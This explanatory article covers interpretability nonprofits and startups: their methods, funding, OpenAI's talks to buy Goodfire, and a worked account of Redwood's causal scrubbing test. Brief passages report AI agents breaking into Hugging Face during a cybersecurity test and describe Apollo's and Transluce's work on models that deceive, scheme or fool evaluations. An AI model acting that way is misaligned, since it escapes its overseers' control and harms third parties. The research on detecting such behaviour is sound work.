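# Interpretability startups and independent nonprofits

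## The organisations and the methods they work on

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. It is needed because engineers don't write the rules a modern model follows. They choose the network's overall design and then run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can simply read the rules off those numbers. Much of this research happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2021 several organisations outside the labs have pursued it too, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire has raised venture capital on the expectation that interpretability will become a business. Redwood and Apollo have since turned mainly to other work. The discussion below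 returns to two questions: whether interpretability can support a commercial market, and why some of these groups moved away from it.

### What happens inside a model that gives a false answer

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The right answer is Canberra.

A behavioural evaluation judges a model by what it outputs or does, without looking inside it. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, an evaluator might ask it a thousand questions about capitals and report the share it gets wrong. She could also reword the questions, or check whether the model answers differently when a user seems to expect "Sydney". The cause of the error is harder to find this way. Training may never have given the model a usable link between Australia and Canberra, or the link may exist but something else in the computation outweighs it. Both faults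 produce the same wrong answer, but the first calls for better data and the second for a change in how the model uses what it already has.

To tell them apart, a researcher can examine the model's internals, meaning its weights and activations. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and the activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Each word of the question becomes a long list of numbers, and each layer transforms the lists from the layer before. Transluce's launch letter described the activations of a model's neurons, the individual units of the network, as megabytes of arbitrary numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find something in them that a person can understand.

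A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name, such as "Australia" or "capital city". Features are hard to find because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

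Sparse autoencoders are a tool for pulling the overlapping patterns apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the pattern for one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the present input, and b is a constant. In a common design, training penalises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, and the total of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, and the reconstruction always leaves something out. For the question about Australia, the few features that remain active might be those for "Australia", "capital city" and "Sydney". A person or another AI model then looks through the texts that activate each feature and proposes a label, which can be wrong.

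Researchers at Goodfire have recently questioned how much of this machinery is necessary, although Goodfire's *About Us* lists sparse autoencoders among the work its team pioneered. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nick Cammarata re-examined a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats, and concluded that it responds to a V shape the two have in common. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a companion post on language models, in which Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That result shows that the model's predictions on any one input depend mostly on a small share of its neurons, but not that a person can say what each of those neurons does.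 For that, Goodfire relies on automatically written explanations that predict when a neuron will respond. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, replied to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models.

Researchers use probes to look for something more specific in the activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations converted into a probability. To build one for false claims, a researcher runs a few thousand true and false statements through the model, records the activations for each, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. If the probe then gives a high probability of falsehood while the model is answering "Sydney", that is evidence that the network contains information that counts against its answer. But the probe may have picked up something that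 merely went along with falsehood in the training statements, such as an unusual pairing of words.

Steering changes a model's activations rather than only reading them. The researcher multiplies a feature's pattern by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations while the model runs. If strengthening the "capital city" feature changes the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the feature helps cause the answer, which a probe alone cannot establish. Steering can also be used to control a model, and it was part of Goodfire's first commercial pitch. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, compared it to brain surgery on the model. Steering too strongly usually damages the rest of the output.

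A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit might move information about Australia to the position where the model produces its answer and combine it there with "capital city" to favour Canberra, while a second path favours whichever Australian city appears most often in the training text. Such an account would explain a wrong answer about Australia's capital and predict other mistakes, such as naming Istanbul instead of Ankara as Turkey's capital. The tools in Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* help researchers find such paths and draw them as graphs. Drawing a path does not prove that the model depends on it, and Redwood tried to develop an exact test of that dependence with causal scrubbing.

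The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the specific computations a network performs. Elhage and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Probes and steering require much less understanding of those computations. A probe can be useful to someone who doesn't know how the network produced the activations it reads, so a group can give up on reverse engineering and keep using probes.

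Apollo Research gave the strongest safety argument for examining models' internals when it launched. It expected that sufficiently capable models would be able to fool every behavioural evaluation, so an auditor would need at least some access to internals. Transluce similarly wanted its users to be able to search for cases where features related to deception are active inside a model but absent from its output. Getting access is a practical obstacle for any outside group, because probes and sparse autoencoders require activations, which only the developer can supply for most leading models, whereas anyone with an account can run behavioural tests on a commercial model. Apollo also conceded in its launch post that interpretability was not yet good enough to use effectively on the best models of 2023.

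### The four organisations

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, introduced itself in October 2021 as a Berkeley research lab with ten staff under Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito. Its first stated aim was "applied AI alignment", which meant taking ideas for making AI systems do what people intend, including transparency, and working out how to use them in practice. That August it had begun training a classifier to read a model's story continuations and reject any in which somebody gets hurt, a project that did not involve model internals.

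Apollo Research started in London in May 2023 with a team of eight under Marius Hobbhahn. Apollo Research (2023) set out to detect deception in AI models, which it defined as a model appearing to share its developers' aims while hiding that it does not. It divided the work between an interpretability arm and a behavioural arm. The organisation began as a nonprofit project and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026.

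Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in 2024, in June according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture investor. Ho and Balsam came from a recruiting startup, and McGrath had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation with venture investors. Deng described its first aim as giving developers tools to understand, edit and debug their models.

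The nonprofit Transluce launched in October 2024. Its founders are Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, who had worked on using AI agents to interpret other models. They wanted to build open tools for understanding AI systems and "steering them in the public interest". They showed three tools at launch. One wrote descriptions of what neurons respond to, and another let users inspect and steer those features. The third searched for unwanted behaviour without looking inside the model, so it could work on models such as GPT-4o whose weights are not public.

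### Whom they answer to

A nonprofit has no owners. Its board is responsible for a charitable purpose, and American law forbids the organisation to pass its earnings to insiders. It may sell services, but most research nonprofits live on grants and donations. This gives funders a good deal of influence, since they can decline to renew their support. To limit this influence, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out any money that would give a funder editorial control. The policy also discloses that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, giving from their personal holdings, supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025. A new project can also use the legal status of an existing charity, which acts as its fiscal sponsor, as Apollo did with Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit.

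A venture-backed company sells shares to investment funds. The funds expect most of their companies to fail and need the few successes to return many times the original stake, so a modest, steady consultancy is a disappointing result for them. Until its revenue covers its costs, the company must raise more money from investors before the money from the last round runs out.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It can take venture capital, as both Goodfire and Apollo have. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Shareholders still elect the directors, and members of the public cannot sue if the directors fail to strike that balance. Directors may therefore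 put the purpose ahead of profit in a particular case, but there is little to compel them to do so.

As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission above other considerations (Apollo Research, 2026). The company also had to buy its intellectual property from the nonprofit side at a price set by an outside valuer, because a charity cannot give its assets to private owners. Apollo had already said in 2023 that it might one day sell interpretability tools and that it was wary of the incentives that would follow.

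### What would count as a market

A company whose customer-service chatbot keeps giving false answers of the "Sydney" kind wants fewer of them, whether the remedy is a probe, a better prompt or a newer model. A commercial market for interpretability exists if customers like this one pay, out of their own budgets and more than once, for results that depend on access to model internals and that simpler methods do not deliver as well or as cheaply. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A firm staffed by interpretability researchers can also earn money from ordinary consulting, and that revenue would be little evidence of a market for interpretability.

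Some customers may want the explanation for its own sake. A laboratory with a model that predicts disease might pay to learn which patterns the model uses, and a better prompt can't substitute for that explanation. Goodfire pursues both kinds of work.

Investors can pay a great deal for a share in a company before any customer has paid for a result, because the share's price reflects what the company might become. When Goodfire raised its first round, Nnamdi Iregbulem of the lead investor, Lightspeed Venture Partners, predicted to Deng that its tools "will serve as a fundamental primitive in AI development". Goodfire's February 2026 announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, gives a valuation of $1.25 billion and names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute as partners, but contains no revenue figure. It also reports that Goodfire used interpretability during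 training to halve one model's hallucinations (confident false statements). A customer might well pay for that result, but the announcement does not identify one that has.

Use of a tool is also weak evidence of a market for interpretability. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the users of Docent, its tool for analysing records of what AI agents did, yet Transluce received no revenue from AI developers as organisations in 2025. The same appeal puts earned revenue at about 20% of Transluce's funding but doesn't specify how much of it, if any, came from interpretability. Docent studies behaviour, so even its paying customers would belong to a different market from interpretability.

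### What would count as a change of direction

For the second question, an organisation counts as changing direction when it stops or sharply cuts work on model internals that used to be a main line of its research, and moves the people and money to something else. A new legal form doesn't count by itself, since Apollo, for example, could have become a company and kept its interpretability arm.

Some announced pivots stay within interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written in December 2025 by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a "strategic pivot" from ambitious reverse engineering to problems chosen for their direct use in making advanced AI safe. The team lowered its ambitions for complete explanations but continued to study model internals. Goodfire also stayed within the field when it moved from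 debugging tools towards shaping what models learn in training.

Redwood never promised to be an interpretability lab, so when it left the subject it dropped one of several approaches to alignment. Apollo's break was sharper because interpretability was half of its research agenda in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) also named it as a focus of the work the grant would support. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* (2026) lists the science of scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), advice to governments and a product for monitoring AI agents, but does not mention interpretability.

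Transluce is harder to classify. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes Transluce's work as research and evaluations that improve public understanding of how models behave, whereas its launch letter covered models' internal representations as well as their behaviour. But its fundraising appeal still lists new interpretability methods among its achievements, and a change in how an organisation describes itself is poor evidence of how its researchers spend their time.

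## Funding rounds, grants and takeover talks

Goodfire has announced three funding rounds, in which it sold shares to investors for a total of $207 million. A startup's first substantial round is usually called its seed round, and later, larger rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. Only Goodfire's Series A took place in 2025.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors named |
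|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 15 August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital |
| Series A | 17 April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons |
| Series B | 5 February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt |

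Torrence, who covered the Series B for Bloomberg, put Goodfire's total funding at $209 million, which is $2 million more than the three announcements add up to. The difference may be an early investment that Goodfire never publicised.

### What the investors were buying

Goodfire's product changed between rounds. In 2024 it was raising money for tools that would let any developer debug a model. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* centred on Ember, a platform meant to give customers "direct, programmable access" to a model's internals. By the Series B in February 2026, Goodfire was describing a "model design environment" that its own researchers used and that it shared with customers, and it sought "a few select design partners" who wanted custom models. This is closer to joint research than to selling standard software, and Goodfire was still working out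 the product with its first customers when it raised the round.

Deedy Das, the Menlo partner behind the Series A, explained his reasons in Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). He expected AI models to be everywhere and people to be unwilling to let systems they don't understand govern their lives. He compared relying on such systems to flying in a plane whose autopilot nobody can explain. As evidence that Goodfire could meet the demand he forecast, Das relied mostly on the people it had hired, including Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo who had pioneered the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, and Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic.

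Das also wrote that Goodfire had made "key strides" in commercialising its research. He quoted Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, on the value of Goodfire's tools for studying a DNA model. But the only revenue figure in his post is for Eric Ho's previous company, which Das said had more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue.

Existing investors led both of Goodfire's later rounds. Menlo joined the seed round before leading the Series A, and B Capital joined the Series A before leading the Series B. Existing investors often know more about a startup than outsiders do, so their decision to invest again is some evidence of its value. But they also benefit when a new round raises the price of the shares they already hold. The new investors in the Series B, including DFJ Growth, Salesforce's venture arm and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt,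 had no previously announced stake in Goodfire, so their participation is a somewhat more independent judgement of the price.

### Anthropic's stake

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A. Menlo Ventures called this Anthropic's "first direct investment into another company", and PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* cites a similar report from The Information, a technology news site.

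The word "direct" matters because Anthropic was already connected to Goodfire through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund for AI startups that Menlo runs with Anthropic. Menlo supplies the money, and Anthropic offers the startups credit to use its models. Goodfire's seed round was one of the fund's first investments, and Goodfire was the fund's first company to raise a Series A. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic. The two firms' decisions to back Goodfire in 2025 therefore shouldn't be counted as independent judgments on interpretability.

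Neither Goodfire nor Menlo disclosed how much of the $50 million Series A came from Anthropic, but it would have been a small expense for Anthropic, which had raised 70 times as much as the whole round the month before. PYMNTS noted that Anthropic had said it would use some of that $3.5 billion to deepen its own research in mechanistic interpretability.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a scientific reason for investing in Goodfire's press release, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer. Companies choose such quotations to promote a deal, and Anthropic may have had other reasons too. A stake could bring it closer to researchers it might otherwise have tried to hire. It could also help Anthropic secure Goodfire as a supplier, since Goodfire announced at the same time that it would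 pursue projects with frontier model developers.

The supplier explanation is the most relevant to whether a market exists, but buying shares in a supplier is different from buying its services. Anthropic could have made the same investment because it found the science promising and wanted Goodfire to survive, without expecting to become a customer. Only payments for work on Anthropic's models would be evidence of demand.

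Goodfire did not name Anthropic among its Series B investors, but its list ends with "and others", so Anthropic may have taken part. An investor that does not take part in a round normally keeps its existing shares, although the new shares reduce its percentage of the company. In November 2026 The Information still described Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed".

### How to read the $1.25 billion valuation

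A startup's valuation is the price of one newly sold share multiplied by the total number of shares, counted either before or after the new investment. Goodfire did not specify which valuation it reported, and the size of the Series B investors' stake depends on which it was.

If $1.25 billion is the value after the round, they paid $150 million for 12% of Goodfire:

150 ÷ 1,250 = 0.12

If it is the value before the round, the new money brings the total to $1.4 billion, and they received about 10.7%:

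150 ÷ (1,250 + 150) ≈ 0.107

SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that the company "is now valued at $1.25 billion", which fits the first reading better. But the reporter may have been rewording the announcement, so 12% is only the likelier figure.

Investors paid $150 million. The rest of the valuation is the value of the other shares at the price per share those investors paid.

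Investors could also pay this price while thinking that Goodfire will probably fail. Suppose a fund believes the company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $20 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The expected value is $2 billion, so shares at a $1.25 billion valuation look like a good purchase. The $20 billion outcome might require a large market for interpretability, but the fund could buy the shares if it merely thought such a market was possible.

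Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their investment before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Goodfire has not published its terms, but under a common arrangement the Series B investors could take back their $150 million if the company were sold for $300 million. With ordinary shares, their 12% stake would bring them only $36 million. Because a preferred share is safer than an ordinary one, multiplying its price by the total number of shares tends to overstate what the company is worth.

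Unless its spending grows very fast, Goodfire can use its Series B to pay for several years of research that a company dependent on its first sales could hardly afford. Goodfire said it would keep investing in basic research and put more effort into training, and cited its hallucination experiment as an example of what its methods could do.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

The Series B is Goodfire's latest announced round, but a possible acquisition has since been reported at a much higher price. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. The talks took place over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The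 evaluation group METR found that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

Seyfferth (2026) reported the same news in German on 16 November, in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*. The article relays The Information's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

A price of $5 billion would be four times Goodfire's valuation in the Series B it announced in February 2026. If Goodfire had issued no shares since, the Series B investors would have received $600 million for their $150 million if they held 12%, or about $536 million if they held 10.7%. Anthropic, if it kept its stake, would have profited from a sale to one of its main competitors.

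The talks concerned "a possible acquisition or partnership", according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata had once done interpretability research at OpenAI, so an acquisition would have brought back a former employee along with his new colleagues. Altman's interest suggests that OpenAI cared about Goodfire's researchers and their ideas. A buyer with that motive may pay a high price for a company with very little revenue.

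OpenAI had not bought Goodfire by 16 November, the day it signed agreements with four independent assessors to study its models from the inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names Goodfire as one of the four. Goodfire's position as an assessor is awkward because OpenAI had recently considered buying it and a rival of OpenAI had invested in it.

In one respect, OpenAI's talks with Goodfire are better evidence of a market for interpretability than Anthropic's investment is. OpenAI had an urgent practical problem, and its leaders turned to a company that studies model internals, which suggests they saw a use for interpretability that their existing methods did not fully cover. Still, a price discussed in talks is weaker evidence than a price paid, and an acquisition would happen only once. It might even shrink the market, since OpenAI could keep Goodfire's methods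 for itself and other companies would lose the largest independent supplier. Repeated contracts with several labs would be better evidence, even if they totaled far less than $5 billion.

### Grants and other income at the nonprofits

Philanthropists were paying for interpretability work outside the frontier labs before Goodfire existed. Redwood's main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It awarded Redwood about $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022. Both grants were for general support, so Redwood could spend them on any part of its work. Together they were nearly three times the size of Goodfire's seed round. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded about $1.5 million to help start Apollo.

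These amounts should be compared with the $207 million that investors put into Goodfire, not with its $1.25 billion valuation, because a grant is money that an organisation receives and spends. Goodfire raised about seven times as much in its Series B alone as Redwood received from those two grants.

Investors consider whether a company's shares will rise in value, while grantmakers concerned with AI safety consider whether the work would reduce risk and whether it would happen without the grant. Research that customers would pay for is a poor candidate for a grant, because the money would do more good elsewhere. A large interpretability grant therefore shows that the funder thought the research valuable, and it may also mean that the funder didn't expect a market to support it.

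General support makes it easier for an organisation to change direction. Redwood could move its researchers from interpretability to other safety work without first returning money or finding a new funder, although it still had to persuade Open Philanthropy that the new work deserved the next grant. Goodfire would find such a change harder because its investors bought shares in an interpretability company. It would have to convince them that another business could justify the price they paid. Goodfire's continued commitment to interpretability therefore stems partly from how it raised money, not purely from its judgement of the science.

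Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic donated their own money to support Transluce's research in 2025, but neither company paid it anything. Some of these donations may reflect support for independent oversight in general more than for interpretability, since Transluce does both.

Apollo has moved furthest from its original funding and now has venture investors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) advertises Watcher, its product for monitoring AI agents, at the top of the page. A company can monitor an agent from its actions and messages, without access to its activations. If Watcher sells well, Apollo will have found a market for AI safety work, but not necessarily for interpretability.

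## Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, a formal test of explanations

Companies and nonprofits that explain models' behaviour need a way to show that their explanations are right. Redwood worked on this problem between 2021 and 2023. A plausible explanation can be badly incomplete. For example, a researcher might find a component that favours "Sydney" as Australia's capital but miss two others that do the same.

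In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, posted in December 2022, Lawrence Chan, Buck Shlegeris and six colleagues objected that interpretability researchers tested their explanations with ad hoc methods. The usual method was ablation, in which a researcher disables a component and measures how much worse the model performs. Each team chose its own ablations, and a reader had to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth to judge the result. Redwood wanted a procedure that could check explanations automatically, much as programmers run tests on software, so that larger teams could work on larger models.

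### The indirect-object circuit and path patching

A month earlier, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues had published Redwood's best-known explanation of a language model. The co-authors included Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-founded Transluce, and Shlegeris. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually gives the right answer, "Mary", which is the indirect object.

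Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". The later heads, which the team called name movers, copy the remaining name into the answer. When the team kept the circuit and replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output, the model retained 87% of its preference for the right name.

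The team used path patching to trace the connections between heads. This method changes only what one component sends to another, whereas ordinary patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, which affects everything downstream. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe it in a 2025 paper, the researcher gives the sending component its activation from a second sentence and recomputes the receiving component while holding selected other components at their original values. She then puts the receiver's new value into a run on the original sentence. If the answer changes, the connection carries information that affects the answer.

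Path patching tests one connection or group of connections at a time. Causal scrubbing, which drew heavily on the indirect-object work, tests all the claims in an explanation at once and produces a single score.

### How the test works

The researcher draws the model as a graph, G, in which each node is a computation and each arrow carries a result to the next node. She may redraw the model, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the output stays the same on every input in the dataset. She then draws a simpler graph, I, whose nodes compute things a person can name, and matches each node of I to a node of G. Every arrow in I must have a counterpart in G. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a match is unimportant.

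Redwood Research illustrated causal scrubbing with a model that reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D reports whether either check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

This hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If A registers only whether the first number exceeds 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should do just as well as its activation on (8, 0, 4). If C is unimportant, its activation on any input will do. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps in the same run, working backwards from the output:

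1. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct label.
2. For D, pick a random input on which D should have the same value. (8, 0, 4) qualifies because one of its first two numbers exceeds 3.
3. For A, pick another input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one that agrees about the second number, such as (2, 3, 9). For C, pick any input at random.
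4. Treat the inputs to A and B in the same way. A receives the 9, but its second and third numbers come from a random input.
5. Run the model's real components on this patchwork and compare the output with the label from step 1. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss, a measure of prediction error.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should roughly match the unaltered model's, even though hardly any component has received the reference input.

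Redwood replaced a component's activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with zero or their average, to test the claim that an unimportant component carries no relevant information about the current input. The component might never produce a zero, so the rest of the network could respond to one unpredictably. An activation from another input is one the network might normally encounter, but it has no connection to the right answer for the current input.

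However, the result depends on the dataset. The hypothesis sorts inputs into groups without describing how A encodes its answer, so if two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. The test also needs suitable inputs to swap, which may not exist. Redwood pointed out that there is probably only one text on the web with a given first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a given surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. The two inputs must also agree exactly, which is awkward when a component represents a continuous quantity such as length.

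The score compares the scrubbed model's loss with two others:

score = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − model loss)

The random loss is what results from shuffling the correct labels, so that the model's answers have nothing to do with them. If the random loss is 0.7, the scrubbed loss 0.3 and the unaltered model's loss 0.2, the score is

(0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80%

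The score can exceed 100% if scrubbing improves the model, and it can also be negative. It therefore isn't a true fraction, and a score of 80% doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains four-fifths of what the model does.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood first applied the test to a tiny model that it had already studied by hand. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It is right on 99.99% of random strings, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30.

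A person could do the task by reading from right to left and keeping a running count, adding one for each ")" and subtracting one for each "(". The string is balanced if the count ends at zero and never goes negative. Redwood thought the model did something similar. Redwood numbers layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer.

| | Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Score |
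|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check for equal numbers of "(" and ")"; head 2.1 checks that the count never goes negative | 0.52 | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| 2a | As 1b, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on what head 0.0 computes at the first parenthesis | 0.55 | 88% |
| 2b | As 2a, with a formula for how head 0.0 encodes the proportion of "(" | 0.53 | 88% |
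| 3a | As 1b, and head 2.1 combines separate checks made at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| 3b | As 3a, with a more accurate account of the proportion the model uses | 0.68 | 84% |
| 3c | As 3a, with the sources of head 2.1's input at each position specified separately | 0.69 | 84% |
| 3d | As 3a, with those sources grouped into one important part and one unimportant part | 0.81 | 81% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% |

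Scores generally fell as the claims became more specific, because a specific claim permits more swaps. A single run of the full hypothesis uses up to 51 different inputs. The swaps particularly lowered the score of hypothesis 3a because head 2.1 responds to any sign of imbalance and received a separately chosen input for each position, so one misleading input could flip the answer.

The test helped Redwood improve its account. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score from 88% to 93%. Redwood also found that head 0.0 pays some attention to earlier parentheses as well as later ones, and accounting for this raised another score from 77% to 84%. But no one would have realized from the 88% score that hypothesis 1a was missing something, because the right feature and the slightly wrong one usually agree in random strings.

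Some scores were harder to defend. Hypothesis 3c scored seven points higher than 3a, although it is more specific and should have done no better. Redwood concluded that the gain was spurious and came from choosing more inputs independently, which diluted the misleading signals. In a control for hypothesis 2a, researchers replaced the output that heads 1.0 and 2.0 receive from head 0.0 with its output on a random string, as if that output did not matter. The score fell only from 88% to 84%.

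The baseline explains much of this. The model is extremely confident, so shuffling the labels produces many confident mistakes and a very high random loss. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A rule that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57 and score 87% under the formula. Redwood's full hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, which is worse than this rule. Redwood's researchers acknowledged the comparison after publication but argued that the result was still meaningful, because the scrubbed model was overconfident and would do much better if its probabilities were rescaled. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that outsiders had no reason to care about such numbers without much more justification.

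### Induction heads

The other case study concerned a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. Such models learn to continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" appears again, the model predicts "Curie". Anthropic's researchers had named the heads that do this "induction heads".

In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each word what the previous word was. At the second "Marie", an induction head in the second layer searches for a position whose previous word was "Marie", finds "Curie" and copies it. The query represents what the head is searching for, the keys represent what the query is compared with at each earlier position, and the value is what the head copies.

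*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) used a different baseline from the parentheses study. Redwood gave the induction heads an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and then measured how much of that 0.053 gap each hypothesis recovered. The 35% for the first hypothesis below therefore can't be compared directly with the 72% for parentheses. Redwood also measured only words after which induction tends to help, and scores were lower when it included every word.

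| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Induction heads also use the typical effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys use the last three words | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads operate without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but three of those heads behave in queries as if they attended only to the current word | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
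| 5. As 4, with exceptions for when the previous-word head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account describes a real mechanism, but the induction heads lose most of their contribution when restricted to it. These heads also match longer sequences, so a repeated "Madame Marie" is a stronger cue than "Marie" alone. Some first-layer heads look for earlier copies of the current word, which matters for the query. Hypothesis 3 scored highest because it made fewer claims about those first-layer heads, but Redwood preferred the lower-scoring hypothesis 4 because it was more specific. The exceptions in hypothesis 5 are quite arbitrary. For instance, the previous-word head behaves differently after curly quotation marks and after "a" or "an".

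When Redwood described the first experiment to some of the Anthropic researchers who had written about induction heads, they guessed the score roughly correctly. They evidently knew that the simple explanation left a lot out. Causal scrubbing measured how much it left out and guided the search for what was missing.

Variengien used causal scrubbing at Redwood to test his own team's indirect-object circuit. He scrubbed the attention heads outside the circuit but left the layers of neurons between them intact, because the original paper had made no claims about those layers. Shlegeris later called the results "mediocre". The circuit had looked better in the original test, which replaced the other heads' output with averages.

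### How a false hypothesis can pass

A low score is evidence against a hypothesis, but a high score doesn't prove it. Redwood gave an example from the indirect-object circuit, where some heads counteract the name movers. An explanation that omits these opposing heads can overestimate the name movers' contribution, which can hide the fact that other components are missing too.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, used small programs whose workings they knew exactly to examine the problem. The method did well in their first experiment, which tested 24 hypotheses about the fixed order in which a program added four digits. Correct hypotheses had a loss near zero, and the loss grew as hypotheses got more of the order wrong.

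They then built a program that adds up a list of numbers and mistakenly adds 2 to the total, so that its answer is always off by 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. Their false hypothesis was that the program ignores this last number, so causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number from a random list. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the program's mistake. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes 1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is

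0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2

which is the same as before. The random loss is 6, so the false hypothesis scores (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 100%.

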